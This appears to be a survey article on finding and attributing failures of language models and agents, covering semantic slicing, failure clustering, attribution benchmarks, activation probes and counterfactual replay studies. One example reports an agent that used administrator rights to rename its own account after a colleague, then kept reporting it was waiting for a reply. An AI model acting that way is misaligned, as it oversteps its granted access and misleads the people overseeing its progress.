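The reviewer could avoid the mistake by gathering all the gift requests before judging the agent. That is easy if the shop's records mark which requests are for gifts, but many interesting criteria aren't recorded. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses a language model to find every example that meets a criterion stated in words, a method called *semantic slicing*.

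Yang and colleagues' main example is a classifier that flags toxic comments. A developer notices that it has flagged several harmless comments that mention Muslims and suspects a general problem. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to the subject indirectly, such as by mentioning Saudi Arabia. SemSlicer instead asks a yes-or-no question about each comment, in this case whether it refers to Muslims or Islam. In one configuration, a strong model answers the question for eight sample comments, and a smaller, cheaper model uses those answers as examples when it labels the whole dataset. Yang and colleagues estimate that this costs $1.70 for 6,000 comments, compared with $432 for human annotators.

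SemSlicer's selections are imperfect but accurate enough to reveal weaknesses. Yang and colleagues compared them with 26 slices whose true membership they knew from human annotation, product categories or the way the data had been written. The best fully automatic configuration had an average F1 score of 71.6%. F1 is high only if most of the selected examples belong to the slice and most of the slice's examples are selected. Classifiers did significantly worse than average on seven of the 26 slices, and SemSlicer's versions revealed all seven. For example, one toxicity classifier classified 93.5% of comments correctly overall but only 75.0% of those that referred to Black people. On SemSlicer's version of that slice, its accuracy was 79.0%.

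SemSlicer produced one false alarm. A hate-speech classifier was 70.6% accurate on texts about gay people, close to its overall accuracy of 69.4%. On the texts that SemSlicer selected, its accuracy was 63.8%, low enough to look like a weakness. The choice of examples had again made a group appear harder than it was, though this time because of mislabelling rather than a search for errors.

Citing Johnson's study, Yang and colleagues treat slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses and semantic slicing as a way to check them. This is sensible as long as the two steps use different data. If the shop tries a hundred criteria on the same 1,000 requests, a few will probably show a high failure rate by luck, and the shop can find out which ones only by checking them on later requests.

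### Grouping failures by how the model fails

A fixed dataset may contain too few examples of a weakness to reveal it. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write new test questions for the model under study. The system starts with questions from an existing benchmark and builds a search tree. Each node holds a question, a reference answer, the tested model's answer and whether that answer was wrong. The model that writes the questions can search the web and run Python code to establish the reference answer.

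ProbeLLM expands the tree in two ways. "Macro" steps write questions on topics unlike those already covered, while "Micro" steps make small changes to an existing question, such as substituting a different name or quantity. To choose which node v to expand below a parent u, it computes

p̂(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

Here p̂(v) is the share of questions generated from v that the model got wrong, N is the number of times the search has visited a node, and β controls how much the search favours nodes it has visited less often. Suppose u has 12 visits and β is 0.5. A question with six failures in ten expansions scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. A question with one failure in two expansions scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The search tries the second question next, despite its lower failure rate, because two expansions provide little evidence about it.

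After the search, a language model describes what went wrong in each failed answer. ProbeLLM embeds this description together with the question, so failures on different topics can have similar embeddings if the tested model made the same kind of mistake. A clustering algorithm then finds dense groups of failures and leaves the rest unassigned.

Another language model describes each group from a few failures at the group's centre and several at its edge. Each edge failure comes with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly, to keep the description from being too broad. In the shop's case, comparing a failed gift request with a successful one might show that only the failed one involved a voucher. But the shop can't estimate how often gift requests fail from a handful of successes.

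Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM on 12 models, with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks. The models got 31% to 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. ProbeLLM searches for questions that cause failures, so users should not expect failure rates like these. It also found more groups of failures than the existing benchmarks revealed, for instance 11 instead of 2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the five models with reported figures, 32% to 51% of the failures did not fit into any group.

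Five annotators, four of them doctoral students, judged the groups. Shown four failures from one group and one from another, they identified the one that didn't belong 93% of the time. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the descriptions 4.3 for faithfulness to the examples and 4.5 for usefulness in diagnosis. These are good results for coherence, but Johnson's participants also found descriptions that fitted most of the images, and this fit told them little about whether the descriptions were correct. Huang and colleagues do not report testing whether the model fails more often than usual on new questions selected using a description.

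Some indirect evidence suggests that past failures predict new ones. On four of the five benchmarks, the failure rate rose as the search went deeper, as expected if a model is more likely to fail on questions derived from its earlier failures. However, the question writer may also have made the questions harder in general as it went along. Comparing these questions with equally difficult ones derived from successes would help separate the two explanations.

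Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a group of failures that share an error mechanism or underlying cause. But as with ErrorMap's labels, failures with similar descriptions don't necessarily share a cause.

### Can people learn to anticipate failures?

If failure patterns do predict errors, people who learn them should be better at judging when to rely on a model. In a 2023 study by Hussein Mozannar and colleagues, learning patterns in the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, did not make participants more accurate when they used it to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many school and university subjects. Similar teaching had helped people classify images with another model's assistance. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why the teaching had not helped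 with the language model.

They first checked whether there were any patterns worth teaching. They measured a group of inputs by its *coverage*, the share of all the model's failures that fall in the group, and its *error ratio*, the group's failures divided by its successes. The shop's gift requests have a coverage of 20/200, or 10%, and an error ratio of 20/80, or 0.25. The misleading slice of 20 requests has an error ratio of 4.

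Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by labels already in the datasets, such as the subject or the school curriculum standard that a question tests. Group membership therefore couldn't depend on whether the model had answered correctly, which rules out the selection effect in the gift example. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning at least one failure for every two successes. In a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors. A user who had learned the older model's five groups would have found most of them out of date after an upgrade.

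All five mathematics subjects in MMLU passed the threshold for GPT-3.5-turbo, so their labels add little to the simpler warning that the model was bad at mathematics.

The next test was whether automatic methods could find these known patterns. A language model scored how well each method's descriptions matched them, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The clustering method from Mozannar's study never scored above 3.25, and descriptions with a score of 3 often left out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the failed questions and asking what they had in common did better in most cases, with scores from 2.9 to 4.5. A method that gave GPT-4o both failures and successes scored lower than the failures-only method in six of seven comparisons. Contrasting failures with successes is therefore not enough by itself, though unlike ProbeLLM, that method did not pair each failure with a similar success.

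As with Domino, the scoring rewards a method for finding known patterns but does not penalise it for reporting false ones. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge the full set of patterns a method produces.

In the last part of the study, 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then learned the automatically generated patterns from Mozannar's study and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large relative to the differences between people (a standardised effect of 0.88). Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice, since there was no comparison group that repeated them without any teaching.

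The benefit varied greatly by subject. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts, but fell from 50% to 8% for machine learning and from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues found that people seemed to have matched some of these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. Even when a pattern is accurate, users forecast badly if they can't tell which inputs it covers.

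The improvement in anticipation is compatible with Mozannar's finding that teaching did not improve joint accuracy, because the two studies had different participants and measured different abilities. A user can anticipate a failure just by recognising that the model is likely to be wrong, but to improve joint accuracy they must also give a better answer than the model would have. At an error ratio of 0.5, the model answers two-thirds of the questions correctly. A user who avoids it on all of them and gets half right will do worse than one who never learned the pattern.

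## Can a reader of the transcript find the step that caused a failure?

A shop that can forecast its agent's failures knows which requests to watch, but to repair the agent it also needs to know where a particular run went wrong. *Failure attribution* is the task of identifying the component or step responsible for a failed run. Usually a person or a language model reads the finished trajectory of a run known to have failed and names a single *decisive step*.

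Researchers use different definitions of the step that caused a failure, so they can pick different steps in the same run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent used its administrator rights to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

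Wang and colleagues look for the *origin*, the earliest step with an error that led to the failure, and choose the decision to rename the account. In the Who&When benchmark, the decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided the failure. By that definition, it is arguably the step where the agent sent the message, because the real Alex could have answered it whatever the agent's own account was called. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, look for the step that made the goal unreachable. There may be no such step, since the agent could have written to the right person on any of the 81 turns.

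### Who&When and its labels

Who&When (2025) contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems on questions from two benchmarks for AI assistants. In the 126 *algorithm-generated* runs, a manager agent assembled a team of experts for each question. The 58 *hand-crafted* runs come from Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file reader, a programmer and a terminal agent. Human annotators named the responsible agent and the decisive step in every run.

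*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) lists three ways the benchmark's creators asked a language model to find the step. In All-at-Once, the model reads the whole transcript; in Step-by-Step, it judges one step at a time; and in Binary Search, it repeatedly chooses the half of the transcript it thinks contains the mistake. The highest accuracy in finding the step was 25.5% on the algorithm-generated runs and 8.8% on the hand-crafted ones. Hand-crafted runs average 52 steps, compared with 9 for the others, so a random guess would be right only 4% of the time instead of 12%.

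Current models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the labelled step in 52% of algorithm-generated runs and Claude Opus 5 in 51%. The best result on hand-crafted runs was 39%, by Claude Opus 4.8. Naming the responsible agent was easier, and Opus 5 did so in 82% of the hand-crafted runs. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 algorithm-generated and 28 hand-crafted runs, so a single hand-crafted run would change a score by almost four percentage points.

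These scores measure agreement with the human labels, which are open to question. Wang and colleagues had a language model, Claude, read 88 of the runs without seeing the labels and name the origin of each failure. It chose the labelled step in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier origin doesn't contradict the label, because the origin and the labelled step are defined differently. Often the agents' plan already contained a wrong assumption, and they acted on it at the labelled step. The 11 later origins cast more doubt on the labels, because in most of these runs the agents repaired the labelled error and a different fault caused the failure. Correcting the labelled step would not have prevented the failure in those runs. Wang and colleagues checked these 11 cases by hand, but they have no figures on how well Claude's other judgements agree with those of human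 readers.

They also found a more basic problem by searching the raw transcripts. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, and the run crashed. In 25 of these, the software running the experiment then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. They may still have found real mistakes, and correcting one might have let the agents finish before the crash. But a method can be scored as fully correct for blaming the web surfer when a content filter ended the run.

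### Labels made by breaking a successful run

Researchers can avoid some of these doubts by causing the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replayed successful runs exactly up to a chosen point and then injected an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which presents an attribution method tested on this benchmark, it kept only the injections that turned success into failure. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 source benchmarks and 15 agent frameworks, with 18 kinds of error. Each label gives the responsible agent, the step and the kind of error, and comes from the injected error rather than an annotator's reading of the transcript.

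Knowing what broke these runs doesn't show that agents fail this way on their own. Every run starts as a success, whereas natural failures also happen on tasks the agents can't do at all. The selection also guarantees that each run contains an error that changed the outcome, while a natural failure may contain several such errors or none. *ParaRecover* (2026), a benchmark for agents that call several tools in parallel, combines both kinds of failure, using real runs to reflect natural errors and injected errors to control variety and difficulty.

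Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, set five conditions for treating injected failures as evidence:

- The fault corresponds to a documented kind of failure.
- A simple rule that looks for marks left by the injection can't find it.
- Runs with and without injections are statistically similar.
- The labels don't depend on any detector.
- People confirm that the fault is real.

Their own injected failures did not meet these conditions. In one set, each edit left an inconsistency in the record that a simple rule detected perfectly. In the other, the evidence was too weak to tell whether the first three conditions held. Zhao and colleagues left *Who&When Pro* out of their benchmark partly because its documentation does not show which failures come from the same original run, so they could not treat the failures as independent. Until someone runs such checks, high accuracy on injected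 failures may partly reflect skill at spotting injections.

### Failures without a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif investigated how often a natural failure has a decisive step. They used τ-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop and succeeds if the database ends in the right state. They studied *silent* failures, in which the agent misses the goal without crashing or raising an error.

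They divide these failures into *harmful actions*, which make the goal unreachable, and *omissions*, in which the agent stops while the goal is still reachable. If the agent from the earlier example pays the customer $40 for her coffee grinder and nobody can amend the refund, the payment is a harmful action and therefore the decisive step. If the agent reads the outdated policy, apologises and hands her over to staff, the shop can still pay her the full $80, so no step has made the goal unreachable.

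Naagarajan and Streif replayed each failed run and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still bring the database to the right state. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made this impossible. Such a step occurred in 36.4% of the airline failures and 2.3% of the shop failures.

For omissions, they followed a convention and labelled the point where the agent gave up, meaning the hand-off to a human or the last step that used a tool. This point is nearly always at the end of the run, so a rule that always picks the last step, whatever the transcript contains, was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs by Llama models. Some runs had only one step, so no method could have picked the wrong one. This was true of 14 of the 34 failed runs in the set where the rule scored 88%.

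GPT-4o read the same transcripts and did worse than the rule on all three sets. On longer runs it tended to name an early mistake, which could reasonably be called decisive. Naagarajan and Streif then told another model, Mistral-24B, that the labels mark an omission at the step where the agent gives up. Its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Much of its error had come from looking for a different kind of step than the labels marked.

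Guessing by position lost its advantage on failures that had a verified decisive step. For 38 such failures, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing, which does so well because these runs are short. The last-step rule's high scores therefore came from the labelling convention and are little evidence of how agents fail.

The share of failures with a verified decisive step varies widely, so the 11.1% is not a general rate for agents either. On τ²-bench, a newer version of the test, the share for GPT-4.1 was 63.3% of failures on retail tasks and 87.4% of failures on telecoms support tasks. For a coding agent, it was 7.6% when the repaired program had to pass its tests, but 52.4% when it was enough that the reference repair could still be applied.

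An omission has causes even if it has no point of no return. The agent that handed the customer over may have done so because it read the outdated policy, and giving it the current one might have prevented the failure. Opening the outdated policy could then be the decisive step under Who&When's definition. Naagarajan and Streif's database check can't find a step like this, because it applies the correct actions itself and doesn't test what the agent would have done differently.

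### Measuring the gain over guessing by position

Labels in other benchmarks also cluster at certain positions, though less strongly. On Who&When, always naming the first step is right in 15.9% of the algorithm-generated runs, and always naming the last is right in 12.1% of the hand-crafted ones. Naagarajan and Streif propose that researchers subtract this from a method's accuracy and report its *positional lift*:

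L = Acc(f) − A_pos

Here Acc(f) is the accuracy of method f, and A_pos is the accuracy of the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle and last step respectively. Because this picks the best rule with hindsight, the rule is also chosen on a random half of the runs and scored on the other half. A method that beats all three rules must be using information other than a fixed position. A method with a lift of zero or less may still be using the transcript's content, but it is no more accurate than the best position rule.

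They applied this correction to published results on Who&When. RAFFLES has a judge propose an answer and an evaluator criticise it, in repeated rounds. CHIEF builds a graph of how the steps depend on one another. *AgenTracer* labelled failed runs by replay and error injection, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on them. CORRECT is another published method.

| Method | Runs | Accuracy | Lift | Clear advantage? |
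|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Algorithm-generated | 51.6% | +35.7 points | Yes |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer to the task | Algorithm-generated | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
| CORRECT | Algorithm-generated | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer, not given the answer | Algorithm-generated | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original Who&When method | Algorithm-generated | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Hand-crafted | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
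| RAFFLES | Hand-crafted | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer | Hand-crafted | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Hand-crafted | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original Who&When method | Hand-crafted | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

Naagarajan and Streif call an advantage clear if the 95% interval for the lift lies above zero. On the hand-crafted runs, CHIEF and RAFFLES barely meet this criterion, with intervals that start at 2 points.

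The result also depends on which simple rules a method is compared with. Always naming the *second* step is right in 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more often than the best original Who&When method. RAFFLES, CORRECT and AgenTracer score well above 26.0%, so they must be using information from the transcripts.

None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves reliably beat positional rules on agent transcripts. Language models did beat them on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a written mathematical solution. On its school-level problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B found the step 52% of the time, compared with 19% for the best positional rule. A reader can check a line of algebra from the page alone, but judging an agent's action often requires knowing what was in a database or on a website.

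### Detecting a failure from the agent's activations

Before looking for the decisive step, someone has to notice that the run failed, which is hard when the agent ends with a polite hand-off. Naagarajan and Streif tried to detect failures from the agent's internal activations. They recorded the activations h_t just before each step t and compared them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of activations in successful runs:

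z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

The formula measures how many standard deviations the activations are from normal, averaged (as a root mean square) over all d dimensions. A run's score is its largest z_t. The method needs examples of successful runs but no labelled failures.

The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, scores based on the activations reached 0.787, while a similar comparison using embeddings of the transcript's text reached 0.551. Counting the steps gave 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer.

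The text embeddings did poorly partly because of the set-up. On a different set of runs, in which GPT-4o played the customer instead of a smaller open model, they reached an AUROC of 0.805, about the same as the activations. The activations did worse on failures in which no tool returned an error, with an AUROC of 0.624. If only 5% of runs fail, and a combined detector wrongly flags a tenth of the successful runs, only about a quarter of the runs it flags would be failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to decide which runs people should review first.

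Unusual activations help predict that a run has failed but are a poor guide to the decisive step. The step with the most unusual activations matched the label in 53%, 31% and 12% of runs on the three Llama sets, far less often than the last step did.

### Failures with several valid explanations

Some researchers object that asking for a single step is often a mistake, because readers can reasonably explain the same failure in different ways. A benchmark that accepts only one answer then marks other good answers wrong. Naagarajan and Streif found some support for this in TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent transcripts in which annotators had marked the errors. The annotators had marked more than one error in 81.1% of the transcripts, with an average of about four. Wang and colleagues also recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs they analysed.

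Who&When's definition works especially poorly when a run has multiple faults. Suppose the refund agent reads the wrong policy and also enters the wrong order number. If either mistake alone would have made the refund fail, correcting only one would not make the run succeed, so neither is decisive. In other runs, correcting any one of several steps would be enough. The agent looking for Alex Turner might have succeeded if it had addressed its message correctly or checked the recipient at any time while it waited.

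Readers may also disagree because the transcript leaves out something they need. TraceElephant (2026), an attribution benchmark, gave judges the full record of each execution. According to Zheng and colleagues' summary, it found that complete traces can substantially improve attribution accuracy.

A judge can also gather evidence for itself. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, in which a language model investigates failed programming runs by executing code and running tests. Its best version agreed with human annotators almost as well as they agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.833 compared with 0.929). However, it only had to categorize failures, not find the step that caused them, and the benefit of running code depended on the model. *AgentRx* (2026) instead derives rules from tool specifications and company policies, checks each step against them, and gives the judge a list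 of violations. In the refund example, such a list could point the judge to the step where the agent paid less than the current policy requires.

Even an ordinary transcript often shows that something is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 68 of their 95 failed runs contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief or action before the run failed, though the agents acted on it in only seven. When a transcript lacks such evidence, a reader may need information from outside it.

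Better evidence can settle disagreements about what happened, such as whether the agent opened the current policy or the old one. But if several corrections would each have prevented the failure, better evidence can't determine which step to blame. Even a complete record covers only the run that took place, so it doesn't show what the agent would have done after a correction.

### What the diagnosing models represent internally

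Zheng and colleagues examined whether language models contain information about the decisive step but don't express it when asked. They studied seven small open models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) that read the transcripts, not the agents that had failed.

Zheng and colleagues first trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a model's activations. For each step of a transcript, a probe took the activations at the step's last token and learned to predict whether annotators had labelled that step decisive. On new transcripts, the probe chose the step it scored highest. With Qwen 7B, the best of three prompting methods found the labelled step in 14% of algorithm-generated runs, while the probe found it in 48%. On hand-crafted runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

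The evidence doesn't fully support that name. The probe was trained on labelled examples, while the model had no training on the benchmark. The probe may have learned where labels tend to fall, or which agents annotators tend to blame. Position alone is unlikely to explain the whole result, since always naming the second step scores only 26% on the full set of algorithm-generated runs. But Zheng and colleagues report no positional baseline, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects an understanding of the failure. Training a second probe on only the step's position and the agent's name would help separate the effect of these cues from that of understanding.

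They also tried to get this information into the models' answers, using a method they call *grafting*. It works on *attention heads*, the components of a network that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zheng and colleagues selected up to five "locator" heads, whose attention most often fell on the labelled step in the training examples, and up to five "writer" heads, which contributed most to the step number in the model's answer. For a new transcript, the method takes a vote among the locator heads to pick a step, then changes the activity of the writer heads to favour that step's number. This raised Qwen 7B's accuracy from 14% to 30% on the algorithm-generated runs but only from 7% to 11% on the hand-crafted ones.

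Because grafting intervenes on the network, it shows that changing the writer heads can change the answer. It doesn't establish that a weak connection between the two groups of heads caused the original errors. Zheng and colleagues had used the labels to choose locator heads that vote accurately, so making the model repeat those heads' vote would improve its answers whatever had caused the errors. A test of whether the model normally relies on the locator heads would be to disable them and see whether its answers without grafting get worse.

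When Zheng and colleagues prompted models directly on the hand-crafted runs, the small models found at most 11% of the labelled steps, while the large commercial models found between 25% and 39%. These step-level results don't fit their description of the commercial models as only modestly better on those runs. They use that description to support their argument that making models larger is not enough to close the gap.

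## What does re-running a failure with one change prove?

To learn what an agent would have done after a correction, you have to make the correction and run the agent again. Restarting the whole task is unreliable because the agent chooses its words partly at random. The second run may take another route and never reach the suspected mistake, so its success may have nothing to do with the correction. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of debugging in multi-agent systems, therefore concludes that success after a full rerun is insufficient evidence that the original fault was corrected.

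*Counterfactual replay* keeps the failed run up to a chosen step and changes one thing there. The shop could test whether the old policy caused the wrong refund as follows:

1. Restore the database, the policy folder and the agent's message history to their state just before the agent opened the old policy.
2. Open the current policy instead, and add its text to the agent's history.
3. Let the same agent continue without help, and check whether the customer receives $80.
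4. Repeat this several times, because the continuation is random.
5. Run the same number of continuations in which the agent's original action, opening the old policy, takes place again.

The last step is the control, in which the agent continues from the original action. Suppose four of five continuations pay $80 after the correction, but three of five also do so after the original action, perhaps because the agent later finds the current policy by itself. The correction has then raised the success rate by only 20 percentage points.

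### How ReplayRCA scores a repair

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this procedure to test how well language models diagnose other agents' failures. The diagnosing model reads the task, the list of tools and the whole transcript. It learns that the run failed but not why. It then names a step t and one action a′ to replace the agent's own action aₜ. The score, which they call *causal repair*, is

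(1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ).

Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and k is 5 for both terms. The second term, the *placebo*, is how often the agent succeeds when it restarts from the same point with its original action.

The failed runs come from OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds and handle product recalls and face traps such as outdated policies. A program scores each run by checking the final state of the records, including whether refunds are correct to the cent, so no human or model has to judge the result. Before each test, the software repeats the recorded actions up to step t and checks that every observation matches the original.

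One failed run resembles the shop's case. A customer had asked for compensation for late deliveries. The agent issued several refunds, sent an email at step 43 and declared the task complete at step 44. The checker rejected the run because a required email was missing or incomplete. The 13 diagnosing models proposed these repairs:

| Step | Replacement action | Models | Successes after replacement | Successes after placebo | Causal repair |
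|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 points |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up a different order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

In the top row, all five continuations succeeded after the new email and one in five succeeded after the original, so the causal repair is 100% − 20% = +80 points. In the bottom row, the agent repeated its own refund at step 42, then wrote the email again from scratch, and succeeded three times out of five. Without a placebo, a diagnosis that changed nothing important at that step would have looked 60% successful.

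The same thing happens across the whole benchmark, where repeating the agent's own action at a randomly chosen step, with no correction, led to success 27.7% of the time. After subtracting the placebo, Canale and Soulis got −0.6 points for these reruns, close to the expected zero.

Canale and Soulis had also excluded failures that were mostly bad luck. Four fairly small models made all but a couple of the 792 first attempts at the tasks, and a fifth model, which the researchers abandoned, made the rest. In 124 attempts, the agent failed for reasons other than a technical fault or reaching the step limit. Canale and Soulis repeated each of these tasks twice and kept the 78 in which the agent failed at least two of its three attempts. They then restarted each run five times from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, and kept the 62 that succeeded at most once.

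The results therefore cover persistent mistakes by weaker agents, and 41 of the 62 came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, they found only three systematic failures in 210 first attempts. The agent recovered from these in 60% to 80% of replays without any correction, so none qualified.

### What the models could repair

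Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points (95% interval 40 to 63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. The 13 models form 78 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about four pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equally good. After Canale and Soulis corrected for this, none of the 78 differences was significant. The models may still differ, since the intervals extend about ten points on either side of each score. Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a ten-point difference would take about 84 failures.

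The ranking also depends on how much the models reason before answering. The Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort because at the maximum they tended to reach their output limit before answering. With a higher limit and maximum effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose from +32.3 to +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

Five of the failures were not repaired by any model in any continuation. Some failures combine several independent mistakes, and a single action may not be able to correct them all. The scores fit this explanation. Average causal repair was +13.4 points where the checker found three or more kinds of error in the final records, compared with +73.5 points where a refund was missing and an email was missing or incomplete.

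A model's agreement with other models about where a run went wrong only partly predicted how well it could repair the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth for causal repair. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.43. Always naming the last step lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's score from +45.2 to +28.1, although this strategy scores well on some labelled benchmarks.

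How well a model repairs a single failure varies more between attempts than its average across failures. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 failures twice under the same instructions. Its averages were +37.1 and +33.5, but it chose the same step only 74% of the time, and its two scores for the same failure differed by 21 points on average. Someone investigating a single important run should ask for several diagnoses and replay each one.

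### Stepping in before the failure

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model can prevent a failure while the run is in progress. Just before each irreversible action, a supervising model received the run so far and could either let the action go ahead or replace it. It could intervene only once per run and was not told whether the run would fail. They mixed the 62 failures with 25 runs that would succeed, and deducted five points for every intervention to discourage needless ones.

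Of the five supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, at +29.1 points after costs, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at +27.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had also produced most of the failures, but without extended reasoning. As a supervisor, it used its maximum reasoning effort and averaged over 8,000 tokens per decision.

GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest at supervising live. On the same 62 failures, its causal repair score was +45.2 after the fact and +30.6 live, before any deduction for intervening. The 14.5-point drop is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). The three other models that performed both tasks showed no clear difference between them, so the drop may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

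Sol's interventions suggest a possible reason. It made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, in 81% of the failing runs, while the other supervisors did so in 41% to 48%. Sol also tended to act early, and in 40% of the runs it intervened before the step it later identified when diagnosing the failure. An agent that reads the right document early can still make the same mistake later. A model diagnosing the failure afterwards can see where the mistake happened and correct it there.

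A shop that wants a model to stop wrong refunds should therefore test candidates on live runs, including runs that are going well, rather than choose one solely by how well it explains past wrong refunds.

### What other replay methods change

Several earlier methods also rerun failed agents, but they differ in what they change and how they guard against luck. *AgenTracer*, for instance, labels the decisive step by replacing the agent's actions with expert guidance.

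*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a method that first re-runs a step without supplying a correction. It keeps the run up to that step, has the agent choose the step again, and lets it continue many times. If the failure rate falls, the original choice mattered. The method can also force a particular action, change a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model.

When a step is redrawn, the agent also redraws every later step. Suppose the refund agent greets the customer, opens a policy and pays the amount in the policy. It opens the old policy 60% of the time, and it did so in the recorded run, which failed. Redrawing the policy choice lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the greeting has the same effect, because the agent then has to choose a policy again. Redrawing the payment changes nothing. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which redrawing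 has a clear effect, which here is the choice of policy.

The rule works in this example, but redrawing alone cannot reveal a mistake that the agent makes every time. If the agent always opened the old policy, the failure rate would stay at 100% no matter which step was redrawn, even though giving it the current policy might fix the problem. Finding such a mistake requires supplying a replacement action. Shah tested the method on artificial models with a known answer, so its accuracy on real agents is still unknown.

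In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) edit the plan or the instructions that a coordinating agent sends to the other agents in a multi-agent system. They run each edit three times and consider the diagnosis validated if at least two runs succeed. If the runs fail, they check whether the agents carried out the edited instruction before drawing a conclusion. In three sets of failed runs, they validated between 15% and 35% of the diagnoses and refuted between 14% and 24%. Between 29% and 67% were inconclusive, mostly in the harder sets. For most of the remaining diagnoses, the edit led to progress but not success.

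One diagnosis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file about train passengers, but the agent had already opened that file. When told to open it again, the agent did so and still failed, and Ma and colleagues counted the diagnosis as refuted. Another case was inconclusive. The coordinator told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for that and scrolled down one screen, so the failure of that run is not evidence for or against the diagnosis.

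Even when the agents carry out the instruction, a failed repair does not rule out the diagnosis, because the diagnosed mistake may be real and the run may also contain another one. Successes need caution too, because DoVer's success rate includes any that would have happened without the edit.

*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses failures that raise no error. It proposes a suspect step, applies a patch based on the diagnosis, and reruns the agent. If the outcome changes, it uses the comparison to refine its choice of step. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the patch is a repair message inserted into the recorded conversation, and the study includes a placebo and patches at the wrong step. Canale and Soulis write that no earlier method, including REFLECT, reports all its scores relative to a placebo at the same step. Both accounts can be correct if REFLECT ran its controls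 as separate experiments.

In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) ask a language model for three small corrections to a step and hold the step responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. A step can easily qualify by luck. If a continuation would succeed 20% of the time regardless of the correction, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

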